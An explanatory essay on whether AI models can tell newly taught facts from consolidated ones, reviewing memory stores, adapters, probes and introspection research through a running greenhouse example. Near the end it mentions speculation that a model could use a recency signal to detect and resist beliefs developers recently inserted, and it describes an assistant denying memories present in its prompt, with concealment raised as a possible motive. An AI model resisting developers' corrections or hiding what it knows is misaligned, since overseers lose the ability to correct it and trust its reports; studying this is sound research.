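# Can an AI model say whether a fact is newly taught or already consolidated?

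## What is a memory state, and what counts as a report of one?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text. They answer questions using the text in front of them and their weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Many products also use ordinary software to store notes between conversations. A fact can be in any of these places and can move from one to another. Its *memory state* is where the system holds it and how long it has been there. A *self-report* is a model's answer to a question about its own state or history. A *provenance report* identifies where a piece of information came from, and a *recency report* identifies when, or how recently, the model learned it. People need these reports to tell whether an assistant is repeating something a colleague typed last week or something from its original training, but it is far from clear that a model has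 any way to get them right.

Suppose a botanist tells her AI assistant on Monday that her field station has named its new greenhouse Pelican. On Friday she asks for the greenhouse's name and how the assistant knows it. The name is "Pelican" whatever happened in between, but the right answer to how the assistant knows it depends on what the system did with the fact during the week.

### Where the fact could be on Friday

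If she never closed the chat, Monday's sentence is still in the context window, the text the model processes when it produces its next word. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, for every token at every layer. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in a *KV cache*. Later tokens attend to that cache, weighting each value by how well its key matches. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the cache as the standard example of short-term memory, one that preserves each token in fine detail but lasts only as long as the window, the cache budget and the session allow. On Friday the model can in effect reread the lesson and see who gave it and what came before and after, but it can name the day only if a date appears in the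 text.

More likely she opened a new chat, and the fact reached the model through an attached memory store. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chat history, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, so deleting the original chat can leave the memory in place. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the company's model Claude write files and read them back on demand. In both cases the fact arrives as text, and what the model can tell about the fact's history depends on what the note records. A note that reads "On Monday the user said the greenhouse is Pelican" includes when the fact arrived and who supplied it, while "Greenhouse: Pelican" includes neither.

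These notes also change while nobody is chatting. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that turns a note about a user's coming trip to Singapore into one about a trip the user took in July 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a similar scheduled process, which reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory store. After such a rewrite, the text the model reads may no longer show how old the fact is or how the user first put it. Below a reply, ChatGPT can list the past chats and saved memories that contributed to it, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. This list is a product feature, separate from anything the model says about itself.

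Overnight training could also have written the fact into the model's weights. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this. One language model extracts facts from conversations and writes about twenty short practice exchanges around each. The assistant trains on those exchanges and then starts with an empty context. The training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. On 1,146 questions about ten long software-development conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 11.8% correctly with no help, 90.1% with the whole conversation in its prompt, and 80.4% from the adapter alone. In one published practice exchange, a user asks where the project does its rate limiting and the assistant replies with the server's address. The exchange doesn't mention the occasion on which the fact was taught.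 An assistant trained on material like that would know the name Pelican on Friday but might never have seen any record of Monday's conversation.

The assistant also knows that a pelican is a water bird, which it learned in pretraining, the original pass over an enormous body of text. Both this fact and the greenhouse's name are in the weights, with no visible label to tell them apart. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to add such a label, called *source-aware training*. The method gives every pretraining document an identifier, then uses examples to train the model to cite that identifier along with its answer. Ordinary pretraining includes neither step.

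| Where the fact is | What the model has to go on | A correct answer to "how do you know?" |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | Monday's own sentence | "You told me earlier in this chat." |
| An attached store | A note in the prompt | "It is in notes from an earlier chat." |
| An adapter or updated weights | Changed weights, no text | "I was trained on it this week, after you told me." |
| Pretraining (pelicans are birds) | Original weights, no text | "I learned it in my original training." |

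Surveys classify KV caches differently. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts them as parametric memory, together with the weights, while *AI Meets Brain* (2025) puts them under working memory. The narrower usage of "parametric", which excludes caches, suits the greenhouse case better because the model can reread a cached sentence. *Parametric knowledge* here means what a model can answer from its weights alone, with nothing supplied in the conversation. Both surveys tie provenance tracking to external stores, and *Learning to Remember* rates parametric memory weakest for auditing and deletion.

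### Consolidation

Moving the greenhouse's name from the chat into an adapter is an example of *consolidation*, which moves a fact from temporary to long-term storage so that the system can discard the temporary copy. AI researchers borrowed the idea from neuroscience. People with extensive damage to the hippocampus struggle to form new memories of facts and events. They also lose recent memories, in some severe cases going back 15 years or more, but keep very old ones. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explained this pattern with two cooperating systems. The hippocampus records an experience quickly, then reinstates it in the neocortex many times. Each repetition changes the neocortical connections a little, until they can support the memory unaided. Slow learning is useful because, in network models,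 learning gradually while mixing new items with old ones finds the structure they share. A separate fast system can store new items at once without disrupting that structure.

Animal experiments count against the view that memories don't move and that the brain instead makes two copies at the outset, one of which fades sooner. In two studies that McClelland and colleagues review, rats with hippocampal lesions made within 24 hours of an experience performed at chance, while rats with later lesions did much better. If the second copy had been complete from the start, delaying the lesion would not have helped.

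The transfer may also be incomplete. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, start from evidence that some memories depend on the hippocampus permanently. In their simulations, a slow learner that keeps rehearsing noisy experiences fits the noise and predicts new cases worse, and they propose that memories consolidate only where this helps with new situations. A memory's age is therefore distinct from whether it has been consolidated. The same distinction applies to AI systems, where a note can stay in an attached store for a year without changing the weights, while an adapter can absorb a fact overnight.

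Long-term memory can also be stored outside a model's weights. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) built an assistant with a fast store for newly taught facts and a slow store that receives them during a "sleep" phase. Both stores are outside the assistant's frozen vision-language model. Mouchon also asked that model whether a fact was new or consolidated, which appears to be the first test of its kind.

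To find out whether consolidation has worked, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, measure how much of a context's benefit a model keeps once the context is gone. They score the original model on relevant questions without the context and again with it; the difference is the *context gap*. Then they update the model, take the context away and score it a third time:

consolidation rate = (updated score − score without context) ÷ (score with context − score without context)

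A rate of 1 means the update recovered the whole gain. The figures from Dennis and colleagues give (80.4 − 11.8) ÷ (90.1 − 11.8), or about 0.88. Zhang and colleagues pair this rate with a retention rate, the share of the original performance that remains on questions the update should not affect. For example, a context stating that A is B's father should change the answer to "Who is B's father?" but not the answer to "What is A's name?" The better variant of their method reached 88.9% consolidation and 99.8% retention after writing fifty facts one by one into a 14-billion-parameter model. The best of the older editing methods reached 28.5% consolidation. The measure is informative only when the gap is substantial, because a model that fails even with the context in view may have a problem other than memory.

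All of this concerns content. For factual updates, the test questions check whether the model can apply the fact, handle a paraphrase and reason from it. An assistant could score a perfect 1 on the greenhouse questions and still claim that it had known the name since pretraining.

### Recall, confidence and recency

Recall is answering "Pelican". Confidence is how sure the model is, or claims to be, and it can be a poor guide even to whether the model knows something. Mouchon measured this with *AUROC*, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test mixed fifteen concepts that Mouchon had taught the system with fifteen that nobody had taught it, and repeated the draw eight times. The model's own rating of its confidence, from 0 to 100, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.618. The probability it gave to "yes,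 I know" scored 0.292, meaning it was usually higher for the untaught concepts. A detector outside the model reached 0.966. Even a perfect confidence score would only separate what the model knows from what it doesn't. By Friday the assistant knows both the greenhouse's name and what a pelican is, so the botanist couldn't use the score to find out which of them is new.

Information about recency can exist inside a network without reaching the user. Researchers look for it with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model on six sets of facts in sequence. Their probes distinguished the first set from the last with about 90% accuracy on entities that were not in the probes' training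 data, and differences in the model's confidence did not fully explain the signal. However, the researchers knew the training order and used it to label the probes' examples. The model may not use the same signal when it describes itself. On Friday, the assistant might name the greenhouse correctly and with full confidence but tell the botanist that it had always known the name, even if a probe on its activations identified the fact as recently learned.

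### When a correct report is introspective

Even if a model correctly says whether a fact is newly taught or already consolidated, its answer may not be introspective. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective.

The description must be *accurate*. Lindsey's examples of failure include models that claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have. In the greenhouse example, "you told me on Monday" is an accurate report of provenance whether the fact is now in the chat, in a note or in an adapter. It doesn't identify which of these holds the fact, so a test of memory state needs a question whose correct answer differs between the states.

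A model can also describe itself accurately without examining itself. For example, it may say it is a transformer because training taught it the phrase. The criterion of *grounding* therefore requires the description to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. An assistant that answers "you told me that recently" to everything is right about the greenhouse, but its answer isn't grounded, because it would say the same about water birds. To test for grounding, researchers could train one copy of the assistant on the name last night and another three months ago, ask both the same question, and see whether the recency reports differ. Lindsey inserts a known concept into a model's activations and checks whether its self-report changes.

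*Internality* requires that a report not depend on the model's own earlier output, as it does when a model infers from its odd replies that something has tampered with it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise the same objection about input in *Can LLMs Introspect?* If the report can be worked out from the prompt alone, it does not demonstrate *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this term with hunger, which a person feels directly and others have to infer from a face or a remark. It also describes a cautionary case in which researchers asked a model about its temperature, the setting that controls how random its wording is. The answer tracked the style of the text the model had just written, and a different model that saw the same text could infer the setting just as well.

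This condition matters most for the Monday fact. If the fact is in the chat or in a dated note, the assistant can explain its origin perfectly, but so could a *text-only observer*, a second model that sees only the same visible text. The explanation is useful but is not evidence of introspection. Even when the fact is in the weights, its content can hint at its origin, because the name of a private greenhouse is unlikely to appear in pretraining text and any observer would guess that a user supplied it. A fair test needs facts whose content gives no clue to their age, and the same prompt in every condition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the second control to a different kind of internal state by altering the hidden activations while keeping the visible text fixed.

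Lindsey's remaining condition is the hardest to check. Suppose researchers stimulate the neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural reply, then finish with "love" because that word has become likely. The sentence is correct, but the model had not registered the state before it produced the word. Lindsey therefore requires a *metacognitive representation*, an internal representation of the state itself, and acknowledges that the experiments offer only indirect evidence for one. In the greenhouse case, a recency signal might only make the word "recently" more probable. To meet the condition, the model would have to represent the fact as something it learned recently and use that representation to answer. It should then also be able to answer indirect questions, such as whether it could have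 named the greenhouse last month.

Singh and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot show that a model is monitoring its own state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity passes a threshold could be highly reliable without monitoring anything as such, so they also want evidence about the model's internal organisation. The botanist could accept such a rule if its answers were accurate and grounded, but she would have less reason to trust it on a kind of fact that nobody had tested.

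## What happened when a model was asked whether a fact was new or consolidated?

Whenever Mouchon asked the assistant where a taught fact came from, it said the fact came from its memory. Its answers showed much less clearly how settled the fact was, since it described 71% of consolidated facts and 42% of freshly taught facts as established knowledge. The model itself never changes, so the meaning of these percentages depends on the text that the assistant's software gives the model at each stage.

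### An assistant with three memories

The assistant produces its replies with an existing vision-language model. Mouchon used either Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, or Gemma 4, with 12 billion, and left the weights frozen. The software around the model keeps a working memory for the current dialogue, the fast store (which the paper calls the "hippocampus") and the slow store (the "neocortex").

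Suppose the botanist shows this assistant a photograph of an odd seedling. A separate frozen network, SigLIP, turns the photograph into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that related images and texts lie close together. The software then finds the closest match in memory and computes a novelty score from it. Raw similarity works badly because SigLIP gives even unrelated pairs a similarity of about 0.72. One new image had a novelty score of only 0.39 based on raw similarity, and the model began to make things up about it. To correct for this, Mouchon measures how similar unrelated concepts usually are, expresses the best match as a deviation from that baseline, and subtracts the result from one. A known concept then scores about 0.14 and a new one about 1.0.

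The software uses the score to choose one of three instructions and adds it to the system prompt, the standing directions the model reads before the user's message.

| Novelty score | How the model should treat the concept | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Known | Assertively, from the retrieved fact |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | Partly familiar | With a suggested identification and a warning that it is unsure |
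| Above 0.65 | New | It describes what it sees, admits the concept is new and asks the user to explain |

If the botanist explains what the seedling is, the software uses a short separate call to have the model judge whether her message contains a fact worth remembering. If it does, the software stores her explanation alongside the embedding, and she needs to explain it only once. The next time the seedling comes up, the novelty score is low. A text-matching network called BGE-M3, which can match a question to a fact even when their wording differs, finds the explanation, and the software adds it to the prompt.

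The software also adds an instruction that the retrieved fact overrides the model's prior knowledge. Without this instruction, Mouchon found, a model shown an abstract image it had learned would describe the image's raw appearance and contradict what it had been taught. In a test with three corrected facts, the base models gave the corrected answer for two but missed the height of Mont Blanc, for which the taught value was 4,806 metres and their usual answer was 4,810. The full system got all three right with both models.

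Sleep begins on command or when the fast store fills up. The software merges the recent entries into *prototypes*, which are representative entries in the slow store. It also trains a small router that estimates familiarity, then empties the fast store. None of these steps changes the weights of Qwen or Gemma.

### Why the novelty decision is made outside the model

Mouchon used a separate detector to decide which concepts were new because the model's own confidence was a poor guide. When the model sampled its words at random instead of always choosing the likeliest, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.51, about the level of guessing. The detector produces no text, so its AUROC stayed at 0.966.

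The 0.966 is for the text score from BGE-M3, not the SigLIP score that sets the tone of the model's answers. The comparison may also be unfair, because the detector checks each query against the stored facts, while Mouchon does not specify whether the model had access to those facts when it rated its confidence. If it didn't, it had little basis for its rating, because teaching had left its weights unchanged. The result is a good reason to put the gate outside the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model misjudges knowledge it actually has.

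### Did the facts survive sleep?

For the retention test, Mouchon taught the system fifty facts, once each, in each of five runs, and then triggered a sleep phase. With the fast store empty and the conversation cleared, the system answered 248 of 250 questions correctly (99.2%). The base model, with no stored facts or conversation to consult, answered none correctly. Results varied very little between runs because the random seed changed which facts the system learned and in what order, while the model always chose its likeliest next word.

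This is good evidence that the slow store held the facts and could supply them unaided. The conversation had to be cleared because the base model could otherwise read the lesson in the chat. In a separate evaluation within one session, it passed the tests of retention, paraphrase and conversational memory just as the full system did. The base model's zero after clearing confirms that it could not have known the facts from pretraining. Comparing the two systems does not isolate the benefit of sleep, because a model with a plain file of notes would also beat one with no notes. The test used a single vision-language model, and Mouchon notes that it does not establish how the effect scales to other models or kinds of fact.

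### What the model said about its own facts

The verbal probe was much smaller, with eight facts and three seeds. Mouchon asked the model about the facts when they were freshly taught and again after sleep. The model always attributed them to memory rather than pretraining, and it never refused to answer or invented a source. The split between 71% and 42% (17 and 10 answers out of 24) came from what the paper calls a "neutral register judge". With only eight distinct facts, the gap could be partly or wholly chance.

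The model could have earned its perfect score on source by answering "from memory" to every question, because Mouchon had taught it all eight facts. Mouchon reports no control questions about facts from pretraining, for which that answer would have been wrong.

The answers about consolidation are harder to interpret. Mouchon reports that the model often said "you taught me this earlier" both when the fact was new and when it was consolidated. That answer correctly describes where the fact came from in both cases, but not where it is now. The paper does not print the question, so readers can't tell whether the model answered it badly.

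The paper also doesn't identify the judge, which might have been a person, another model or a list of phrases. Elsewhere in the paper, "register" means the manner of answering that the novelty score selects, which can be assertive, hedged or inquiring, so the judge may have been scoring tone. "The greenhouse is Pelican" sounds like established knowledge, but it doesn't indicate when the speaker learned it, and a model can say it confidently a minute after being taught it.

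Mouchon acknowledges much of this in the limitations section, calling the probe the weakest of the second system's results and "a preliminary observation rather than a measured effect". The paper's conclusion goes further and describes the system as beginning to tell recent knowledge from consolidated knowledge. Mouchon also reads the result as a reliable "internal state transition" that the model does not yet express clearly. But the transition takes place in the stores, and the model can access only what the software passes to it.

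### Did the prompt differ between the two states?

Qwen and Gemma have the same weights before and after sleep, so they assign the same probabilities to every possible answer when given the same text and images. If the prompts in the probe were identical, the gap between 71% and 42% was random variation. If the gap was real, the model was responding to a change in the prompt. In neither case could it have detected the move from its own weights. A newly downloaded copy of Qwen that had never been part of the assistant would be a perfect text-only observer, because it would behave identically given the same prompt.

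The prompts for fresh and consolidated facts may have differed in several ways that the paper doesn't rule out, most obviously in whether they still included the teaching dialogue. Mouchon cleared the dialogue for the retention test but does not specify whether the probe did the same. If the lesson was still in the chat for the fresh facts but not for the consolidated ones, the model could have read there that it had just been taught the fresh facts. In the correction test, which ran within one session without sleep, the model did attribute its answers to what it "was just taught".

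The instruction about how to answer could also have changed. Sleep replaces individual entries with merged prototypes and trains the familiarity router, and either step might move a concept's novelty score across the 0.35 threshold. In that case, the software would direct the model to hedge before sleep and be assertive afterwards. A judge of register would detect that change even though the model had no information about consolidation.

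The retrieved text is another candidate. Mouchon writes that the system "exposes which store answered" but doesn't specify whether the model sees this or only the user does. If the model saw the label, it failed to use plain information in its own prompt when it described 42% of fresh facts as established knowledge. If it didn't, the prompt may have contained nothing that would have let it answer correctly.

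Even without a label, a small change in wording can make a fact seem more settled. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida" and had them write notes for long-term storage. In 210 of 381 pairs, the models changed "is working" to "works" and left the simple-present version alone. The reverse never happened. When the same models were shown eight-month-old notes and asked how likely the facts were to still hold, their estimates were 16 to 32 points lower out of 100 for "is working" than for "works". The effect on behaviour was less consistent. One model, GLM-5.2, acted on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes without checking, while some other models showed no difference or the opposite one. A rewrite of this kind would produce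 a shift in the direction Mouchon observed, though nothing in Mouchon's paper shows that sleep reworded the facts.

Consolidation can also remove a fact's source. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how a direct statement by the user and an unconfirmed report from someone else can both be stored as "The user lives in Seattle". They tested 49 combinations of memory-writing method and language model, and in 48 of them at least some notes implied more authority than the source had. In the remaining combination, the model kept none of the unauthorised claims. A model that reads only the Seattle note cannot tell who supplied the information, however well it monitors itself.

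Comparing the recorded prompts line by line would settle most of this. Removing the differences one at a time would then show which ones changed the answers. Mouchon's paper does not link to any code or reproduce the probe's prompts, so readers cannot make the comparison themselves.

A defender of the experiment could reply that the assistant is the whole system, including its stores, just as a person includes a hippocampus. On that view, a fact's move from new to consolidated happens inside the assistant, and the probe tests how well the rest of the system passes information to the part that answers. That is reasonable to test, and the botanist would benefit if it worked, though a storage label in the prompt might be enough. But it doesn't test whether a language model can detect the history of its own knowledge.

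Having information in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct report either. *my system denied having memories even though they were* describes an assistant with an attached memory store, whose developer logs every prompt. On 22 August 2026 she told it that she had completed a course on AI safety. It replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of earlier conversations. Yet the prompt contained her message about the course from six days before, in a block of past conversation turns labelled with their speakers. The assistant was generally able to use that block, since twenty hours later it brought up the retrieved memories without being asked. A search of 88 calls with stored memories in the prompt found only this denial, though it may have missed others worded differently.

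The developer considers four explanations: the model overlooked a block at the end of a long prompt, it didn't regard retrieved notes as its own memories, it fell back on a stock phrase, or it had a reason to conceal the memory. She considers the last the least supported, but can't tell the four apart from one case. To separate the first two, she suggests moving the block, which should matter if the model overlooked it, and renaming it, which should matter if the model didn't regard it as memory. At a rate of one denial in 88 answers, a probe of 48 answers would more likely than not contain none. Mouchon's probe was that size if it had 24 answers for each state. A model could therefore get a perfect score on such a small test and still occasionally fail in this way.

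### A change in the store or a change in the model

Mouchon names SCM, a system from two months earlier, as the most similar to the paper's memory design. *SCM* (Shinde, 2026) describes a fast memory that holds seven recent episodes and a slow memory that links concepts in a graph. During sleep, the software strengthens links between concepts that occurred together, then weakens all links by 20%. It also forms new associations by random walks through the graph and deletes low-scoring concepts. According to Mouchon, SCM does not empty its fast memory after consolidation or let the model report whether a memory is recent or consolidated.

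SCM can, however, report some of its own history. Shinde gave it a "self-model", an entry for the system itself in the memory graph, along with running counts of messages, sleep cycles and generated "dreams". When a user asks, it can state how many concepts it holds or how many sleep cycles it has completed. It also stores when each concept was created and last accessed, which could be used to report how recent a fact is. An answer based on these records could be accurate and would change if the records changed, but it would come from a database, and the language model would not need to detect anything about itself.

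Shinde never tested whether those reports are correct. Removing the self-model did not change the benchmark result of 22 out of 22 facts recalled, because none of the questions concerned the system itself. The paper lists a test of introspective accuracy as future work. Its code was not public in April 2026, but the SCM package is now available for download. It includes a "wake summary" that lists what changed in memory during sleep, such as a new employer replacing an old one. This summary reports on consolidation in the ordinary sense, and it too comes from the memory software.

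Both designs leave the language model unchanged. The other system in Mouchon's paper does consolidate into trained weights, but it is an image classifier and cannot describe anything in words, so the paper has no system that does both. The classifier learns 1,000 classes of image in 50 batches. Its fast store keeps examples, and during sleep a simple linear classifier trains on old and new examples together. With image features from a network called DINOv2, it retained 83.5% accuracy on the five oldest batches, compared with 65.8% without replay. With features from another network, I-JEPA, the figures were 77.2% and 25.9%. These figures come from single runs. Rehearsing only the five latest batches was worse than not rehearsing.

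Other researchers have built language models in which consolidation does change the model that generates the answers. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), some layers have "fast weights", numbers that the model updates as it processes text. When the context window fills up, the model makes several passes over the text in it to refine the fast weights, then discards the KV cache. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a model that transfers knowledge from its context into longer-term parameters, then trains on material it generates itself.

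*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) criticizes existing memory systems for having "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex", because experience is never stored in the weights. Its method, CLAM, uses a second network to process the model's activations from each session and accumulate them in a compact summary. This network then uses the summary to generate a small adapter that changes how the model answers. CLAM also keeps a separate buffer of past episodes, so anyone testing what the model can report from its adapter alone would have to switch that buffer off.

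In systems like these, two copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt because they have consolidated different things, so Mouchon's question becomes one about the model. It is still hard to hold the text constant, because the lesson is in the context before consolidation and gone afterwards. A model could reasonably infer from the absence of "Pelican" in its prompt that the name must come from its weights, but that would not distinguish last night's training from pretraining. Comparing a copy trained last night with one trained months ago avoids the problem, because the context can be empty for both.

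### Tests since June 2026

Two later studies are related to Mouchon's question, but neither compared newly taught facts with consolidated ones. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) asked six models whether the second word of a pair had come from the user or from the model itself. When asked immediately after the word, the models identified their own words every time. When asked after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. Each test took place within one conversation, so no fact moved from one kind of memory to another. But the models made many errors about events that were still in their context, which is a reason not to expect precise reports merely because the evidence is available.

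In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge that was in the weights. They gave six models definitions and looked for words that a model failed to produce in 21 attempts but could still pick out of four options. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B kept answering "isolationism" to a definition of "unilateralism". It produced the right word in 20 out of 20 tries when told that the word began with "u", and in none without the letter. Across the English items, giving the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points compared with simply trying again.

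The models could also reply that the word was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it. These replies did not distinguish the words a model could recognise from those it couldn't, and the model's stated confidence was no better than chance. Yet every signal Xia and colleagues computed from the models distinguished failed from successful naming, and two did so before the model produced any output. Those signals didn't identify the kind of failure either, and Xia and colleagues did not ask when a model had learned a word.

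## Does a model's internal state record when a fact was learned?

To some extent, it does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes that could usually distinguish the facts a model learned first from those it learned last. But the signal the probes detected also depends on how much the model practised a fact, so it is a poor guide to when the model learned it. The model could hold such a signal because it changed with each new set of facts, unlike the frozen model in Mouchon's assistant.

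### Six sets of facts, one after another

Krasheninnikov and colleagues took facts from a database of famous people and replaced each of 16,000 names with a random string, so that the model could not rely on what it had learned in pretraining. One training example is a question about when "sjdhf" was born, with the answer "1st century BC". The researchers divided these aliases into six groups, with four questions about each person. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on each group five times before starting the next. In a second version of the data, the aliases were phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and the wording of the questions varied much more.

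Afterwards the researchers asked a type of question that had not appeared in training, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded the model's activations before it answered. The test prompts differed only in the alias, which was random, so someone who saw only the text could do no better than guess which group it belonged to.

The researchers averaged the activations for each of the six groups, took the direction from the first group's average to the sixth's, and measured where the other groups fell along it. Groups 2, 3, 4 and 5 fell in that order. This choice of direction guarantees only that groups 1 and 6 are far apart, so the order of the middle groups is a real finding. A direction based on groups 5 and 6 also put all six in the right order, while directions based on groups 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, misordered a few neighbouring groups.

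The result held in four separate training runs, each with its own aliases, and the lines from these runs were roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues take this as a hint that the direction existed in Llama before their training began. If so, it might also be possible to recover something about the order of pretraining data, but they did not test this.

The groups overlapped heavily, even though their averages lined up. To test individual aliases, the researchers trained a separate probe for each pair of groups on 80% of the aliases and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table shows how often each probe chose the correct group, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

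| | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 52% | 59% | 71% | 84% | 91% |
| **Group 2** | | 53% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| **Group 3** | | | 55% | 73% | 85% |
| **Group 4** | | | | 62% | 78% |
| **Group 5** | | | | | 62% |

The probes could barely distinguish the early groups from their neighbours, and even the two latest groups were hard to tell apart. If an assistant's overnight training left a similar signal, a probe might separate last night's facts from facts learned many sessions ago, but it would be little help in deciding which of two old sessions a fact came from.

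Accuracy dropped to 50% when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels, used a model that hadn't had the training, or mixed all six groups together from the start. The effect also appeared in three sizes of another model, Qwen2.5. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained through a LoRA adapter, probes distinguished the first group from the last with about 85% accuracy, so the effect doesn't require changing all the weights. This setup is the closest match to the greenhouse example, where overnight training stores the name in an adapter.

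### Why the signal is not a timestamp

Later training can change the signal in Llama, so it doesn't record when the model was first trained on a fact. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the finished model on one of the earlier groups again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. Groups that had originally followed it sometimes moved along with it and ended up in reverse order.

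The internal state also reflects how much the model trained on a fact, not only when it last did so. Training on one group fifteen times instead of five moved that group further towards the recent end. The groups stayed in the right order, but the researchers expect that a large enough difference in practice would reverse it, for example thirty passes over one group followed by three over the next. A heavily practised old fact could then look newer than a lightly practised recent one.

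The most puzzling result came from training the model further on all six groups shuffled together. After thirty passes, the group averages were still in their original order, though closer together, even though the model had now seen every group equally recently. A pure measure of recency would have shown no difference. Probes retrained at that point distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, down from over 90%. With the more natural aliases, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 60%. Most of the loss came in the first few passes, after which accuracy stayed roughly flat. The researchers considered whether the signal reflects the average time since all of a fact's exposures, but the flat stretch counts against that too. They leave the exact interpretation open.

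In McClelland and colleagues' account of human memory, the slow system learns safely because it mixes new items with old ones. Thirty shuffled passes are an extreme version of that mixing, so an assistant that consolidated facts by rehearsing them this way would probably weaken the signal as it went. If the botanist mentioned an old fact again and the assistant trained on it that night, the fact would look new.

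The signal also depends on training, which may have little to do with calendar time. If nobody updates the assistant's weights for a year, its activations for a given prompt will be the same at the end of the year as at the beginning. At most, the signal could reflect how much training came after a fact. The experiment is evidence about recency, but it can't show whether a model registers consolidation, because all six groups went straight into the weights and there was no temporary store from which a fact could move.

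### Is the signal just confidence?

A model might be more confident about things it learned recently, or produce larger activations for them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found differences of this kind in a version of the experiment with only two groups. At the last token of the prompt, activations were about 4.5% larger for the group learned later. But at another token, where the two groups' activations were the same size, probes still reached about 70% accuracy.

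For a stricter test, the researchers matched the groups on six properties of the activations at once, including their size and spread. They dropped examples until each combination of values was equally common in both groups, then trained new probes on the rest. As a control, they trained probes on the same number of examples chosen at random. Matching reduced accuracy more than random selection did at only two of the last ten tokens. Matching on seven measures of the model's output, such as how evenly it spread its probability over possible next words, affected the same two tokens. The researchers also had the model continue each prompt twenty times. Matching the groups on how certain and how varied those continuations were lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most of the tokens.

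Confidence measured in these ways therefore can't account for the whole signal. A weakness of the matching is that finer versions leave fewer examples. At the last token, the finest version shown for the activation measures left 14. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that the direction separating aliases the model had seen from those it had never seen puts the six groups in order as well. The cause of the signal is still unknown, but they suggest that both patterns could reflect some notion of confidence that their measures missed.

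### A new name or a new fact?

In the main experiment, everything the model learned about one person came from a single group, so a probe could succeed by responding to the person's alias, without any information about when the model learned a particular statement. The researchers checked this by training a model in two stages that covered the same people but used different questions. For example, a person's date of birth might appear in the first stage and their occupation in the second. Probes identified the stage in which a specific question had appeared only about 60% of the time, and further training on mixed data erased even this weak signal.

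The stronger result applies to the botanist's case because her greenhouse is new to the model. But people often tell an assistant new facts about things it already knows, such as that a long-serving colleague has retired. There is weak evidence that a model internally records when it learned facts like these.

### Training the model to name the stage

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model itself, and not only a probe, could use this signal to identify an alias's group. They took a model that had learned two groups of aliases in sequence and trained it further, on some of the aliases, to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the remaining aliases.

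This recency report does well on several of Lindsey's conditions for introspection. It is usually accurate, and because the aliases are arbitrary, the model could not have worked out the answer from the text. Its success had to depend on what the earlier training had done to its weights. There is less reason to think that the model has a metacognitive representation. The researchers supplied the labels A and B, and the extra training may have done little more than build a probe into the model by connecting one pattern of activations to each letter. A model could learn that connection without representing A as "learned earlier". Rewording the question, or asking which of two aliases the model had met first, would have helped to settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

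The result also doesn't show what a model would say without the extra training, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues list among their unanswered questions. They give no score for the same question before that training, so readers can't tell whether the model started out guessing. The result does show that the information is available to the model's own computations and that training can connect it to an answer.

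Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that a model might use the signal to detect and resist beliefs that developers recently inserted, though whether models notice such insertions unprompted is a separate question.

### Edited facts

Other researchers looked for signs that a fact had entered the weights after pretraining. They studied knowledge editing, which makes a targeted change to a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes classifiers that try to separate edited facts from those learned in pretraining. Each classifier trained on just 126 facts, using the activations in the model's last layer, the probabilities of the most likely next words, or both. The paper reports the classifiers' performance as F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier flags most of the edited facts and few of the others.

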